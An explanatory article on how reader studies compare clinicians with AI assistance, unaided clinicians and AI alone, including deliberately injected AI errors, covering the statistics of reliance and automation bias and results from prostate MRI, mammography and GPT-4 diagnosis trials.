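# Testing human-AI teams against AI alone and with planted AI errors

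## How reader studies with AI work and what each comparison shows

In a reader study, several people, called readers, judge the same set of cases, and the researchers already know the right answers. The design is most common in radiology, where the readers are doctors and the cases are scans, but it also works for doctors diagnosing from written case histories or for people checking facts. To measure what changes when an AI system offers the reader a suggestion, researchers usually compare people who have the AI with people who do not.

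That comparison doesn't show whether the AI would have scored higher on its own, so some researchers also score the AI's answers on the same cases, which gives an AI-only baseline. The usual comparison also shows little about what people do when the AI is wrong, because a good AI makes few mistakes on a set of ordinary cases. To find out, researchers deliberately show readers wrong output, which is called error injection.

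Regulators already treat the machine and its user as separate things to test. Staff of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explain in *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States* (Petrick, Chen and colleagues, 2023) that the agency generally requires a reader study when a clinician has to interact with a device or interpret its output. The readers have to make a judgement that can be scored, such as rating how likely disease is, and asking them whether they like the tool is not a substitute.

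### Cases, readers and repeated readings

Researchers first need to establish the correct diagnosis for each case so they can score readings against it. *AI-Assisted vs Unassisted Identification of Prostate Cancer in Magnetic Resonance Images* (Twilt, Saha and colleagues, 2025) used scans of 360 men. The study treated tissue samples as proof of cancer and at least three years of follow-up as proof of its absence. This standard is imperfect because some of the men with a clear scan never had a biopsy.

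Their 61 readers came from 53 centres in 17 countries, and each judged the same scans with and without the AI. In this crossover design, each reader serves as their own comparison, so a difference between the two conditions cannot come from one group having better radiologists. In the first session, each reader saw half of the assigned scans with the AI's output and half without. Four weeks later, they saw all of the scans again in a new order, with the conditions swapped. If everyone had read without the AI first, improvement from practice alone could have been mistaken for a benefit of the AI.

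The gap between sessions, called the washout period, is meant to let readers' memories of the cases fade. A month or more is common in radiology, according to *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests*, though some researchers use shorter gaps. In *AI-Based Myocardial Segmentation and Attenuation Mapping Improved Detection of Myocardial Ischemia*, a study of heart scans, the gap was at least two weeks. Six readers judged all 119 cases twice, for a total of 1,428 readings, an arrangement statisticians call fully crossed. Twilt and colleagues chose the less demanding split-plot arrangement, dividing readers and scans into six groups so that each reader judged only 60 of the 360 scans.

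Reader studies do not closely resemble routine hospital work. Petrick and colleagues point out that readers in these studies often see only the image, without the patient's history or other test results. Researchers also often use an enriched test set, which contains more disease than readers would see in practice, because they could not learn much about how readers handle cancer from a set with only three cancers. They accept these artificial conditions because they care more about the difference the AI makes than about clinicians' absolute performance.

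### Sensitivity, specificity and the area under the ROC curve

Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that the reader flags, and specificity is the share of healthy cases that the reader clears. A reader can easily raise either one by letting the other fall. For example, a radiologist who sends every patient for a biopsy has a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of zero.

For this reason, researchers often ask for a rating, such as 0 to 100, instead of a yes or no. Each cutoff on that scale gives one sensitivity and one false alarm rate. If only ratings above 80 count as positive, the reader misses a good deal of disease but raises few false alarms, and a cutoff of 20 does the reverse. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against the false alarm rate for every possible cutoff, and the area under the curve (AUC) summarizes it in one number. Guessing gives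 an AUC of 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen diseased case gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen healthy one, with ties counting as half.

The AUC is convenient for comparing people with an AI because most systems produce a score, and the AUC doesn't require choosing a cutoff for it. But patients receive decisions, which depend on a cutoff, and a system with a higher AUC can still do worse at the one a clinic uses.

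Enriching a test set with diseased cases does not by itself change sensitivity, specificity or the AUC, but it does change the percentage of cases read correctly. For example, a reader with a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 90% is right 75% of the time when half the patients are ill, and almost 90% of the time when one in a hundred is ill. However, readers may behave differently when they notice that disease is unusually common, and then enrichment changes their sensitivity and specificity too.

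### Why readers and cases both count

Suppose ten readers each judge 200 cases with the AI and 200 without. That gives 2,000 readings per condition, but these are far from independent, because a faint tumour is hard for all ten readers to see and a careless reader is careless on every case. An analyst who ignores this will report far too narrow a margin of error.

There are two ways in which luck enters. Other readers might have gained more or less from the AI, and other patients might have been easier or harder. A result that should hold for radiologists and patients in general has to allow for both, and the methods that do so go by the name of multireader multicase analysis. Twilt and colleagues used a common one, the Obuchowski–Rockette method. As *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies* sets it out, the AUC of reader j in condition i is a sum of five terms:

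AUCᵢⱼ = μ + τᵢ + Rⱼ + (τR)ᵢⱼ + εᵢⱼ

Here μ is the overall level and τᵢ is the effect of the condition, with or without AI, which researchers want to estimate. Rⱼ is how much better or worse reader j is than the average reader, and (τR)ᵢⱼ is how far that reader's response to the AI departs from the average response. εᵢⱼ is the remaining error, much of it from the particular cases in the set. The model allows these errors to correlate across readers because they all read the same cases.

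Having many cases therefore does not make up for having few readers, yet most studies have few. The systematic review *Multi-Reader Multi-Case Studies Using the Area under the Receiver Operator Characteristic Curve* found a median of six readers per study, and 69% of the studies had fewer than ten.

### The arms of a study and the question each pair answers

Researchers collect answers under different conditions, called arms. The standard study has two arms, one in which readers work unaided and one in which AI assists them. A study can also include an AI-only baseline and an arm in which the AI's output is wrong. What a study can establish depends on which of these four arms it includes.

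| Comparison | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Assisted against unaided | Do people do better with the AI than without it? |
| AI alone against unaided | Which of the two is the better judge of these cases? |
| Assisted against AI alone | Does the person add anything to the machine? |
| Assisted with wrong output against unaided, same cases | Does a wrong suggestion leave people worse off than no suggestion? |
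| Assisted with wrong output against assisted with right output | How far does the person's answer depend on the AI being right? |

Uplift is the difference between a reader's performance with AI and without it. Synergy is a stricter standard that requires the team to beat the better of its two members. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, call this complementarity and say a team achieves it when its error on a set of cases is smaller than both the human's and the AI's. Uplift is easy to get when the AI is the stronger member, because a reader who copies its every answer will improve to its level. Copying can never produce synergy, which researchers still struggle to achieve.

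Synergy means only that the team did better than either the human or the AI alone, so if both are poor judges, the team can achieve it and still be poor. Ferrario and colleagues add that it doesn't account for the size of the gain or the time and effort it took, and that a gain across the whole set can hide a loss for some group of patients.

A fair AI-only baseline also requires scoring the machine by the same rules as the readers, which is impossible with some tools. Early software for computer-aided detection (CAD) in mammography only marked areas for the radiologist to look at, without indicating whether to recall the woman. *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) therefore used two definitions of sensitivity. For readers, it was the share of cancers they recalled for further assessment, and for the software,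 it was the share it correctly marked. The software averaged about two marks per case, so treating each mark as a recall would have sent most healthy women for further tests, which was not the tool's intended use.

### An example with 100 cases

An example with invented numbers shows how the comparisons relate. A reader and an AI separately answer the same 100 yes-or-no cases.

| | AI right | AI wrong | Total |
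|---|---|---|---|
| Human right | 74 | 6 | 80 |
| Human wrong | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The human scores 80 and the AI 90. Perfect selection, which means always knowing which of them to believe, would give a score of 74 + 16 + 6 = 96, with errors only on the four cases that both get wrong.

Now the reader sees the AI's answers and may revise. Where the two agree, the reader changes nothing. On the 16 cases where only the AI is right, the reader adopts its answer 12 times. On the 6 where only the reader is right, the reader keeps the correct answer twice and switches to the AI's wrong answer four times. The team scores 74 + 12 + 2 = 88. That is eight points more than the reader scored alone, so a study with only the two standard arms would report a success, even though the AI alone would have scored two points more than the team.

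To beat the AI, this reader must rescue more cases from the AI's mistakes than they spoil by refusing good advice. Let *a* be the number of times the reader adopts the AI's answer among the 16, and *k* the number of times they keep their own among the 6. The team scores 74 + *a* + *k*, so it passes 90 only if *a* + *k* is greater than 16. This reader overrides the AI six times, rescuing two cases and spoiling four. With *a* at 12, the reader would have needed to keep their own answer in five of the 6 cases the AI got wrong, for a score of 91.

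Measuring the room for synergy requires a case-by-case table of who was right, because the same two overall scores can leave different amounts of room. For example, a human might score 80 and an AI 90. If the human is right only where the AI is also right, perfect selection between their answers would score 90, so choosing between them could never beat the AI. If they never err on the same case, perfect selection would score 100.

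Perfect selection is also a generous upper limit, because nobody knows in advance who is right. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) uses a different benchmark, the best result obtainable by combining the information in the human's and the AI's predictions. In the example, the AI is right in 16 of the 22 cases where the two disagree. A reader who knows only that they disagree does best by siding with the AI every time, for a score of 90. To do better, the reader needs some clue to when the AI is wrong, such as a feature of the scan that the AI tends to misread.

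The team can exceed 96 only by being right where both the person and the machine were wrong. This can happen when a question has more than two possible answers, because their discussion may lead to an answer that neither started with. Ferrario and colleagues treat this as what separates complementarity from reliance, in which the final answer is always one of the two original ones.

### Two rates of reliance

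The reader rejected some good advice and accepted some bad advice, and the score of 88 combines both kinds of failure. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, propose a separate rate for each.

- Relative AI reliance: of the cases where the person started out wrong and the AI was right, the share in which the person ended up right. In the example this is 12/16, or 75%.
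- Relative self-reliance: of the cases where the person started out right and the AI was wrong, the share in which the person stayed right. Here this is 2/6, or 33%.

For each rate, the remaining cases are errors. The reader rejected good advice in 4 of 16 cases, which is under-reliance, and followed bad advice in 4 of 6, which is over-reliance.

Both rates depend on the reader's own answer, so the researchers have to record it before the AI's answer appears. Without it they would know only that the team was right in 86 of the 90 cases where the AI was right, and in 2 of the 10 where it was wrong. The 86 overstates how well the reader used good advice, because in 74 of those cases the AI merely confirmed what the reader already thought. The 2 in 10 makes over-reliance look worse than it was, since the reader would have got four of those 10 cases wrong anyway. Schemmer and colleagues also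 see an ethical difference between a person who gave up a correct answer because of the AI and a person who could not have solved the case alone.

A crossover with a washout supplies an unaided answer, but weeks apart from the assisted one, and people are not consistent over weeks. Alberdi and colleagues reanalysed a British mammography trial in which each reader judged each case with and without CAD. About 28% of the decisions differed between the two readings, and the researchers could not rule out chance variation as the explanation. Having the reader answer, see the AI's output and answer again in one sitting removes most of that noise, but it may also change the behaviour under study. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) lists committing to an answer first among the techniques that can reduce over-reliance, so a study with this design may find less over-reliance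 than ordinary use would produce.

The review *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) describes measuring reliance by the two rates as one of three main views in the literature, and finds little research on whether any of the three holds up across different fields.

### Why researchers plant errors

In the example, relative self-reliance is calculated from six cases, so one changed decision moves it by 17 percentage points. If the AI erred only twice in a hundred cases, there might be one usable case or none. Recruiting more readers does not help much, because they would all be reacting to the same few mistakes. Each reader would have to judge 1,000 cases to provide 60 usable ones at the example's rate.

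Schemmer and colleagues faced this problem in an experiment where about 200 online participants sorted hotel reviews into genuine and fake. Their AI was right on 86% of reviews, so it would have been wrong on about two of 16 reviews drawn at random. They instead showed each participant eight reviews on which the AI was right and eight on which it was wrong. Among participants who saw the AI's verdict without an explanation, relative AI reliance was 30% and relative self-reliance 72%. The selection made these rates measurable, but it also lowered the AI's accuracy to 50%, so a team's result against the AI on this set is weak evidence of whether it would beat the same AI in ordinary use.

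Relying on a real system's natural errors also makes results harder to interpret. AI systems and people often get the same difficult cases wrong, so a poor result may reflect the cases and not the AI's influence. Error injection avoids this problem by keeping the difficulty constant, since researchers can show the same case with correct output to some readers and incorrect output to others. They can change a real system's output on chosen cases, or write all of the output themselves and present it as an AI's. The second method creates a simulated AI, whose errors may not resemble those of any real system.

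### Automation bias, from the cockpit to the mammogram

These experiments stem from a worry, older than modern AI, about automation bias, which is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it. *Augmentation or erosion?* recounts that aviation researchers described the bias first and that evidence from clinical decision support came later. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues studied professional pilots in simulated flights and traced the errors to people using automated cues as a shortcut instead of searching vigilantly for information. People make errors of omission when they miss a problem because the automated system did not flag it, and errors of commission when they carry out a wrong instruction that other instruments contradict.

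*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment that already has most of the arms set out above. Eighty students did a simulated flight task with 100 events that called for a response. Half the students had an automated aid. The aid failed to announce six events and gave a wrong directive on six others, so it was right on 88 of the 100. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that their gauges were always right. Even so, the aided students on average missed 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for those without the aid, and followed 3.92 of the six wrong directives.

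The students with the aid still scored higher overall, at 88.67% against 83.68% for the students without it. The five-point gain came from the 88 events on which the aid was right, and their score was within a point of the aid's own reliability. An average over all events does not show how badly they did when the aid failed.

The British mammography trial that Alberdi and colleagues reanalysed had found no significant effect of CAD on the readers' average sensitivity or specificity. But CAD had missed a cancer in only about 16 of the trial's 180 cases, too few to show how such misses affect readers. The researchers therefore assembled a new set of 60 cases with 30 cancers, 20 of which CAD had missed by marking the wrong place or nothing at all. Twenty readers judged the set with the CAD marks and did so poorly that the researchers then had 19 other readers judge the same cases without CAD.

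On cancers that CAD had left unmarked, readers with the software made the right decision 21% of the time and readers without it 46%. Some of those cancers were probably invisible on the films, but after the researchers excluded six such cases, the figures were still 33% with the software and 54% without it. The researchers suspected that readers had come to treat the absence of a mark as a sign that the breast was normal.

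The comparison is weaker because the two groups contained different people, who were not randomly assigned. Readers without CAD also did somewhat better on the cancers that the software had marked correctly, 90% against 81%. That difference was not statistically significant, but a missing mark cannot explain it, and it may mean that the second group was more skilled or quicker to recall patients. The set was also unusual because the software missed two in three of its cancers. All 20 readers in the first group knew the software from the earlier trial as a sensitive tool, and the researchers did not warn them of the change. Of the ten who returned a questionnaire afterwards, four thought it had missed the same proportion as before.

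## Prostate MRI and breast screening: radiologists with AI compared with AI alone

In the prostate study by Twilt and colleagues, 61 doctors judged 360 scans with and without AI. The AI alone did better than the doctors using it.

### Three results for the same 360 scans

The readers looked for clinically significant cancer, which excludes the lowest grade of tumour and was present in 122 of the 360 men. For each scan, they rated the likelihood of such a cancer from 0 to 100. They also graded anything suspicious on PI-RADS, the standard five-point scale for prostate MRI, and the researchers counted a grade of 3 or more as positive.

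The AI combined the five best algorithms from PI-CAI, an international competition built on more than 10,000 scans. In the assisted arm, readers saw an overall score from 1 to 10 and a map of suspicious spots laid over the scan.

The readers' AUC was 0.882 without the AI and 0.916 with it. Sensitivity rose from 94.3% to 96.8% and specificity from 46.7% to 50.1%, which the researchers translate into three more cancers found and ten fewer false alarms. All three gains were statistically significant.

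The researchers also scored the AI alone, and its AUC was 0.947. With its help, the readers had closed only about half of the gap between their unaided performance and the AI's, so there was uplift but no synergy. Without the AI-alone score, the obvious conclusion would have been that hospitals should give radiologists this tool. But a hospital that cared only about ranking these patients correctly would have done better to use the AI's scores directly.

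Twilt and colleagues chose the number of readers and scans to answer their primary question, whether assisted readers beat unaided ones. They did not design the study to compare assisted readers with the AI alone. They reported 95% confidence intervals for the AUC of 0.927 to 0.968 for the AI and 0.893 to 0.938 for assisted readers, but no significance test between the two. The intervals overlap slightly, which does not mean that the difference is due to chance. Because the AI and the readers judged the same scans, a paired test could be more precise than a comparison of the two intervals.

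The setting also favoured the AI. It had already performed well on patients from the same pool, and only one of the four hospitals was new to it. The readers used an online workstation instead of their own and saw fewer types of image than the hospitals had used for the original diagnoses. The AI might do worse in a hospital with different scanners or patients. Twilt and colleagues consider tests on such data essential before wider use.

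Less experienced readers gained more from the AI. The 34 experts had each read more than 1,000 prostate scans in total and more than 200 a year, and the AI raised their AUC by 0.018. It raised the 27 non-experts' AUC by 0.053, to above that of the experts without AI. The non-experts' specificity also improved, but remained below that of the experts without AI. Twilt and colleagues suspect that non-experts accepted the AI's findings but also kept their own false ones because they were afraid of missing a cancer.

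Readers gave different PI-RADS grades in the two arms in 33% of the 3,660 pairs of readings. They raised the grade in 566 pairs and lowered it in 629, so the overall distribution of grades hardly changed. In 17% of pairs, the reading changed between negative and positive, which would probably have altered the biopsy decision. Some of these changes may have been unrelated to the AI, because readers' judgements also vary between readings weeks apart.

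### Radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's result

For the same reason, Twilt and colleagues could not count directly how often a reader turned down good advice. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Domain Experts Rely on AI Appropriately?*, could, because they collected both answers in one sitting. Eight practising radiologists from the United States, Turkey and Italy each worked through 75 prostate scans, 23 of them from men with clinically significant cancer. They handled each scan in three steps:

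1. The radiologist made a diagnosis, outlined any suspicious area and rated their own confidence.
2. The radiologist saw the AI's answer, cancer or no cancer, with an outline of any lesion it had detected.
3. The radiologist kept or changed the diagnosis.

In a second study, at least 30 days later, the same radiologists read 100 scans, half of them repeats. Before starting, they saw how accurate they, the AI and the two together had been in the first study, and had to answer a question about these figures. This time they saw the AI's answer without first making their own diagnosis.

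| | Radiologists alone | Radiologists with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| First study, accuracy | 63.2% | 66.2% | 69.3% |
| First study, sensitivity | 78.3% | 80.4% | 82.6% |
| First study, specificity | 56.5% | 59.9% | 63.5% |
| Second study, accuracy | not measured | 69.6% | 76.0% |
| Second study, sensitivity | not measured | 83.2% | 87.5% |
| Second study, specificity | not measured | 63.2% | 70.6% |

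In both studies, the assisted radiologists had lower sensitivity and specificity than the AI alone, so they were not simply accepting more false alarms to find more cancers. Chen and colleagues also report AUCs of 0.674, 0.701 and 0.730 for the first study. Each equals the average of sensitivity and specificity, which suggests that the AUCs were calculated from yes-or-no answers rather than ratings, so they are not comparable with the AI's AUC of 0.947 in Twilt's study.

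The first study produced 600 readings, and the researchers' counts show where the assisted radiologists lost ground.

| What the radiologist did | Readings | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI and kept the diagnosis | 416 | 304 |
| Agreed with the AI, then switched away from it | 3 | 0 |
| Disagreed and adopted the AI's answer | 37 | 29 |
| Disagreed and kept their own answer | 144 | 64 |
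| Total | 600 | 397 |

When the radiologists disagreed with the AI, they changed their diagnosis only 20% of the time. In 109 readings the radiologist was initially wrong and the AI was right, and the radiologist switched in 29 of them, for a relative AI reliance of 27%. In 72 readings the radiologist was initially right and the AI was wrong, and the radiologist kept the correct diagnosis in 64 of them, for a relative self-reliance of 89%.

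The radiologists' final answer went against the AI's 147 times, correcting an AI error in 64 readings and replacing a correct AI answer with a wrong one in 83. The difference of 19 accounts for the entire gap between their 397 correct answers and the AI's 416. Choosing the correct answer whenever either the radiologist or the AI had it would have given 488 correct answers, or 81%, so the team had plenty of room to outperform both the radiologists alone and the AI alone.

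Giving the radiologists feedback on their performance did not solve the problem. In the second study, they still disagreed with the AI in 173 of 800 readings and were right in 61. On the 50 repeated scans, their accuracy with AI was 65.7% in the first study and 64.7% in the second, compared with 70.0% for the AI alone. The researchers changed both the feedback and the order of the steps, so one change may have helped while the other did harm.

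Seeing the AI's results next to their own did not improve the radiologists' opinion of it. They rated its accuracy at 2.4 out of 5 after the first study and 2.1 after the second. They complained that it did poorly in the transition zone, an inner part of the prostate. They may have known something useful about its weaknesses and still overruled it too often.

When radiologists in the second study wrongly overrode the AI, they often did so by diagnosing cancer on a scan it had cleared. They were right in 15 of 101 such diagnoses, compared with 46 of the 72 times they cleared a scan that the AI had flagged. Two thirds of the scans showed no significant cancer, so clearing a scan was more likely to be right to begin with. Still, 86 false alarms for 15 extra cancers fits the fear of missing a cancer that Twilt and colleagues suspected in their non-experts.

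The evidence that these radiologists did worse than the AI is weaker than the researchers' tests suggest. Over all 75 scans of the first study, the difference was not significant. It was significant on the 50 repeated scans and in the second study, but the tests drew samples of 400 readings and treated each reading as separate evidence, even though the AI gave only one answer per scan. The researchers' interval for the AI's accuracy in the first study is 64.7% to 73.8%, while an ordinary calculation for 75 scans gives roughly 59% to 80%. The comparison might therefore come out differently with other patients.

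In the first study, Chen and colleagues took a majority vote of all eight radiologists' final answers. The vote was correct on 55 of the 75 scans, three more than the AI. In the second study, the vote was correct on 75 of 100, one fewer than the AI. Few hospitals could assign eight radiologists to every scan, and the three-scan lead may be luck. But voting should help to some extent if different radiologists get different cases wrong.

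### How radiologists weigh an AI's prediction

Assisted readers can perform worse than the AI alone out of stubbornness, but they may also misjudge how much its answer adds to what they already know. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, with 227 radiologists and chest X-rays from 324 patients. Their AI, CheXpert, uses only the X-ray and gives a probability for each of several conditions.

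The researchers independently varied whether radiologists saw the AI's probabilities and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, such as the treating doctor's notes and laboratory results. They ran the experiment in three ways to make sure that the results were not due to memory. One group of 159 radiologists saw different patients in each of the four conditions. Another 33 judged every patient in all four conditions, over sessions at least two weeks apart. The remaining 35 judged 50 patients without AI and then the same patients with it.

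Most chest conditions have no definitive test, so five experienced chest radiologists also judged every patient. The researchers counted a condition as present if the average of the probabilities these five gave was above 50%. Accuracy in this experiment therefore means agreement with experts, and an AI that detected something all five had overlooked would get a lower accuracy score. The results held up when the researchers defined the standard in other ways, including one that used only the clearest cases.

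The AI's AUC was 0.85, higher than that of 78% of the radiologists. A statistical formula that combined the AI's probability with an unaided radiologist's reached 0.88, so the radiologists' assessments contained useful information that the AI's did not. Seeing the AI's predictions reduced the gap between the radiologists' probabilities and the AI's by 18%, but did not make the radiologists more accurate on average. Clinical history, which the AI lacked, reduced their average error by 4%.

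The average conceals two opposite effects. Radiologists improved when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, and they got worse when its probability was in the middle of the range. To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of how a radiologist revises a judgement:

log(final odds) = b × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + d × log(own odds)

Odds are the probability that the condition is present divided by the probability that it is absent. The strength of the AI's evidence is how many times more common its output is among patients with the condition than among those without it. For someone who weighed everything correctly, b and d would both equal 1. The estimates were 0.26 for b and 0.88 for d, so radiologists gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of the correct weight.

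Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of a condition at 30%, and the AI then gives an output that is ten times as common among patients with the condition as among those without it. If the AI's evidence is entirely new, the correct answer is 81%. A radiologist with the estimated weights would say 46%. Agarwal and colleagues call this underweighting of the AI's evidence automation neglect, the opposite of automation bias.

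Automation neglect cannot explain why advice made some judgements worse. A person who moves in the right direction but not far enough will change too few decisions, but the changes they make will be improvements. The researchers therefore looked for another mistake. In the best-fitting model, radiologists treated the AI's opinion as independent of their own, even though both came from the same X-ray. The researchers call this signal dependence neglect.

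Suppose that 10% of patients have a condition. A radiologist notices a shadow on an X-ray and puts the chance at 50%, while the AI puts it at 30%. The AI's result may be a reason for the radiologist to lower the estimate, because it already reflects the same shadow and is low for an X-ray that looks this suspicious. A radiologist who treats the result as independent evidence will instead raise the estimate, because 30% is three times the usual rate. In the researchers' data, when the AI's probability was between 20% and 60%, radiologists raised their own on average, while the model of correct reasoning predicted a decrease.

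Something similar may have happened in the prostate study. When the AI gave a scan a mid-scale score, readers with AI chose PI-RADS 3, the uncertain grade, more often than readers without it. For scans with an AI score of 6, for example, readers chose grade 3 29% of the time with AI and 24% without it.

Because of these mistakes, Agarwal and colleagues conclude that most cases should go either to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone, and few to a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction. If radiologists combined the information correctly, far more cases should go to the two together.

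This conclusion was in the abstract of the paper's first version, from July 2023, and has remained through several revisions. Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023) quoted that first abstract. The wording on AI assistance has become firmer. One revised abstract of *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* states that AI predictions do not always improve performance, while those of November 2025 and August 2026 state that they do not improve it on average. The latest version also stresses that accuracy means agreement with the experts, not with an unobserved truth.

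Work by other researchers supports parts of the argument. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reports automation neglect in a separate experiment. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (2024) also compared radiologists with algorithms on chest X-rays. For several conditions, the radiologists did not beat the algorithms on average, but at least two of them did on a sizable minority of patients. Dividing cases between radiologists and algorithms requires that there be such patients and that someone can identify them in advance.

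The average effect is also a poor guide to how AI affects any one doctor. In Agarwal's data, 48% of radiologists did better with the AI. Co-author Pranav Rajpurkar argued in Harvard Medical School's *Does AI Help or Hurt Human Radiologists’ Performance?* that AI tools should be personalized because their effects vary between doctors.

Reliance can also change with experience, which a short experiment would miss. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced an AI for detecting blood clots in the lungs. Radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the AI flagged at first and 12% by the second year. This growing agreement is an improvement only if the AI was usually right in the cases where the radiologists would once have overruled it.

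### When a combined rule can beat the AI

A hospital can avoid these errors of judgement by combining the AI's and the radiologist's opinions with a fixed rule, so that the radiologist never has to weigh the AI's output. Mastrianni, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics*, worked out when this helps. Under a rule-out policy, the AI clears every patient whose score is below some threshold and a radiologist reads the rest, so a patient counts as positive only if both the AI and the radiologist find something. Under a rule-in policy, patients with very high AI scores count as positive, so a positive result from either the AI or the radiologist is enough.

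How well a rule works depends on whether the AI and the radiologist make the same mistakes. Suppose each detects 80% of cancers and raises a false alarm for 20% of healthy patients. If their results are independent, a rule-out policy detects 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of cancers and cuts false alarms to 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. If they detect exactly the same cancers but their false alarms remain independent, the policy detects 80% of cancers and still has 4% false alarms. Rule-out therefore works best when the two agree on diseased patients and disagree on healthy ones. Mastrianni and colleagues prove this, and the reverse for rule-in, for a broad class of statistical models.

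They then applied the theory to three sets of mammograms for which they had both AI scores and radiologists' assessments:

- **EMBED, from the United States.** The AI was weaker than the radiologists, with an AUC of 0.789 against 0.847. A strict rule-out policy still beat both of them at low false alarm rates, up to about 15%.
- **CSAW-CC, from Sweden.** The AI was stronger, at 0.91 against 0.85. With a threshold at which the AI cleared 80% of healthy women, the combination beat both the AI and the radiologist over most of the range it covered. With looser thresholds it generally fell short of the AI alone.
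- **Radboud, from the Netherlands.** The AI was far ahead of a typical radiologist, whose fitted AUC was 0.921. Every combination improved on the radiologist, and none matched the AI.

The Swedish data show why the threshold matters. A loose rule-out policy passes most women on to the radiologist, who is weaker than the AI, so the result depends mainly on the radiologist. Under a strict policy, the AI makes most of the decisions and the radiologist removes some of its remaining false alarms. When the gap in skill is as wide as in the Dutch data, even a strict policy does not make the combination better than the AI alone.

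The positive results depend on more assumptions than the negative one. For the American and Swedish data, the researchers had only the radiologists' average operating point, and they drew the rest of the curve by assuming its shape was similar to the AI's. The Dutch radiologists had rated every case from 0 to 100, so the researchers could draw a curve from real ratings, though they used those of only one radiologist of middling skill. All three analyses are projections from past readings, and radiologists who knew that an AI had already removed the low-risk patients might recall more of those who remained.

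### Breast screening trials with and without an AI-only comparison

Although their AI did better than the doctors, Twilt and colleagues did not propose using it alone for everyone, citing ethical concerns, regulatory obstacles and a lack of prospective studies, which follow patients from the time of the scan. They suggest letting the AI diagnose only the patient groups for which it is highly confident, with readers and a wider medical team checking before any biopsy. They also think readers might gain more from the AI with more time to learn what its scores mean.

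Breast screening has some of the prospective evidence that prostate MRI lacks. In many European countries two radiologists read every mammogram, so researchers can replace one with an AI while the other still reads every mammogram.

*Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023) reports the results of ScreenTrustCAD, a trial at a hospital in Stockholm. The trial included 55,581 women aged 40 to 74, according to HealthDay (2023). Its main comparison was between the number of cancers detected by one radiologist with AI and by two radiologists. One radiologist with AI was non-inferior, meaning that detection was not worse by more than a margin set in advance.

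AuntMinnie reported that the AI was also on par with two radiologists when it was the only reader. Replacing one radiologist with the AI reduced false positives. Senior author Fredrik Strand told AuntMinnie that the results, together with another Swedish trial, showed that AI could now assist radiologists and replace some of their readings.

This is stronger evidence for AI alone than a reader study can give, because it comes from ordinary screening rather than an enriched test set. But the AI-only result was not the primary analysis, and it compared AI with two radiologists, not with a radiologist using AI. The trial also counted only cancers diagnosed within three months of the mammogram, which is too soon for most cancers missed by the AI and both radiologists to have been found.

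The other trial Strand mentioned, Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI), provides more evidence about missed cancers but no direct evidence about AI alone. It randomly assigned 105,934 women to either AI-supported reading or standard reading by two radiologists. In the AI group, the AI scored each woman's risk from 1 to 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. One radiologist read the mammograms of women with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those of women with a score of 10.

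*Augmentation or erosion?* summarizes the trial's results. Radiologists with AI support detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with standard reading, and the number of readings fell by 44%. The researchers also counted interval cancers, which are found between screening rounds and include cancers that readers missed. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the standard group. AusDoc presented this as a 12% reduction, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase, so the trial showed only that AI support was not appreciably worse on this measure. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

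MASAI tested a system in which the AI determined how many radiologists read each mammogram, with a minimum of one. It is good evidence that this system can replace standard double reading. But because the trial had no AI-only group, it does not show how many of the additional cancers the AI would have found by itself, or how many the radiologists caught among women with low AI scores.

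## The GPT-4 diagnosis trial and what counts as AI alone

An AI that reads scans works directly from the image, so researchers can score it without involving a human reader. A chatbot answers whatever somebody types, so to score it alone, researchers must first decide who types and what they say. This choice affects how to interpret the best-known result on doctors and chatbots, from *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024). GPT-4, the large language model (LLM) that then ran the paid version of ChatGPT, did much better on written cases by itself than doctors did with access to it.

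### Fifty physicians and six written cases

In late 2023, the researchers recruited 26 fully trained physicians and 24 residents, who were still in specialist training. They randomly assigned half to use GPT-4 as well as their usual resources, such as Google and the medical reference site UpToDate, and half to use only the usual resources. Everyone had an hour to complete up to six cases, and the median participant finished five.

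The cases described real patients and came from a collection that researchers had used to test diagnostic software in the 1990s. The cases had never been published, so GPT-4 could not have learned the answers in training. For each case, participants named three possible diagnoses, listed the findings for and against each, chose the most likely one and proposed up to three next steps, such as tests. Two physicians graded each answer without knowing which group it came from, and discussed any answer on which their scores differed by more than 10%.

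The primary comparison was of total scores, with a median of 76% for physicians using GPT-4 and 74% for those without it. After adjusting for differences between physicians and between cases, Goh and colleagues estimated the benefit at 2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −4 to 8. GPT-4 may therefore have helped the physicians a little or done slight harm, but it is very unlikely to have raised their scores close to its own.

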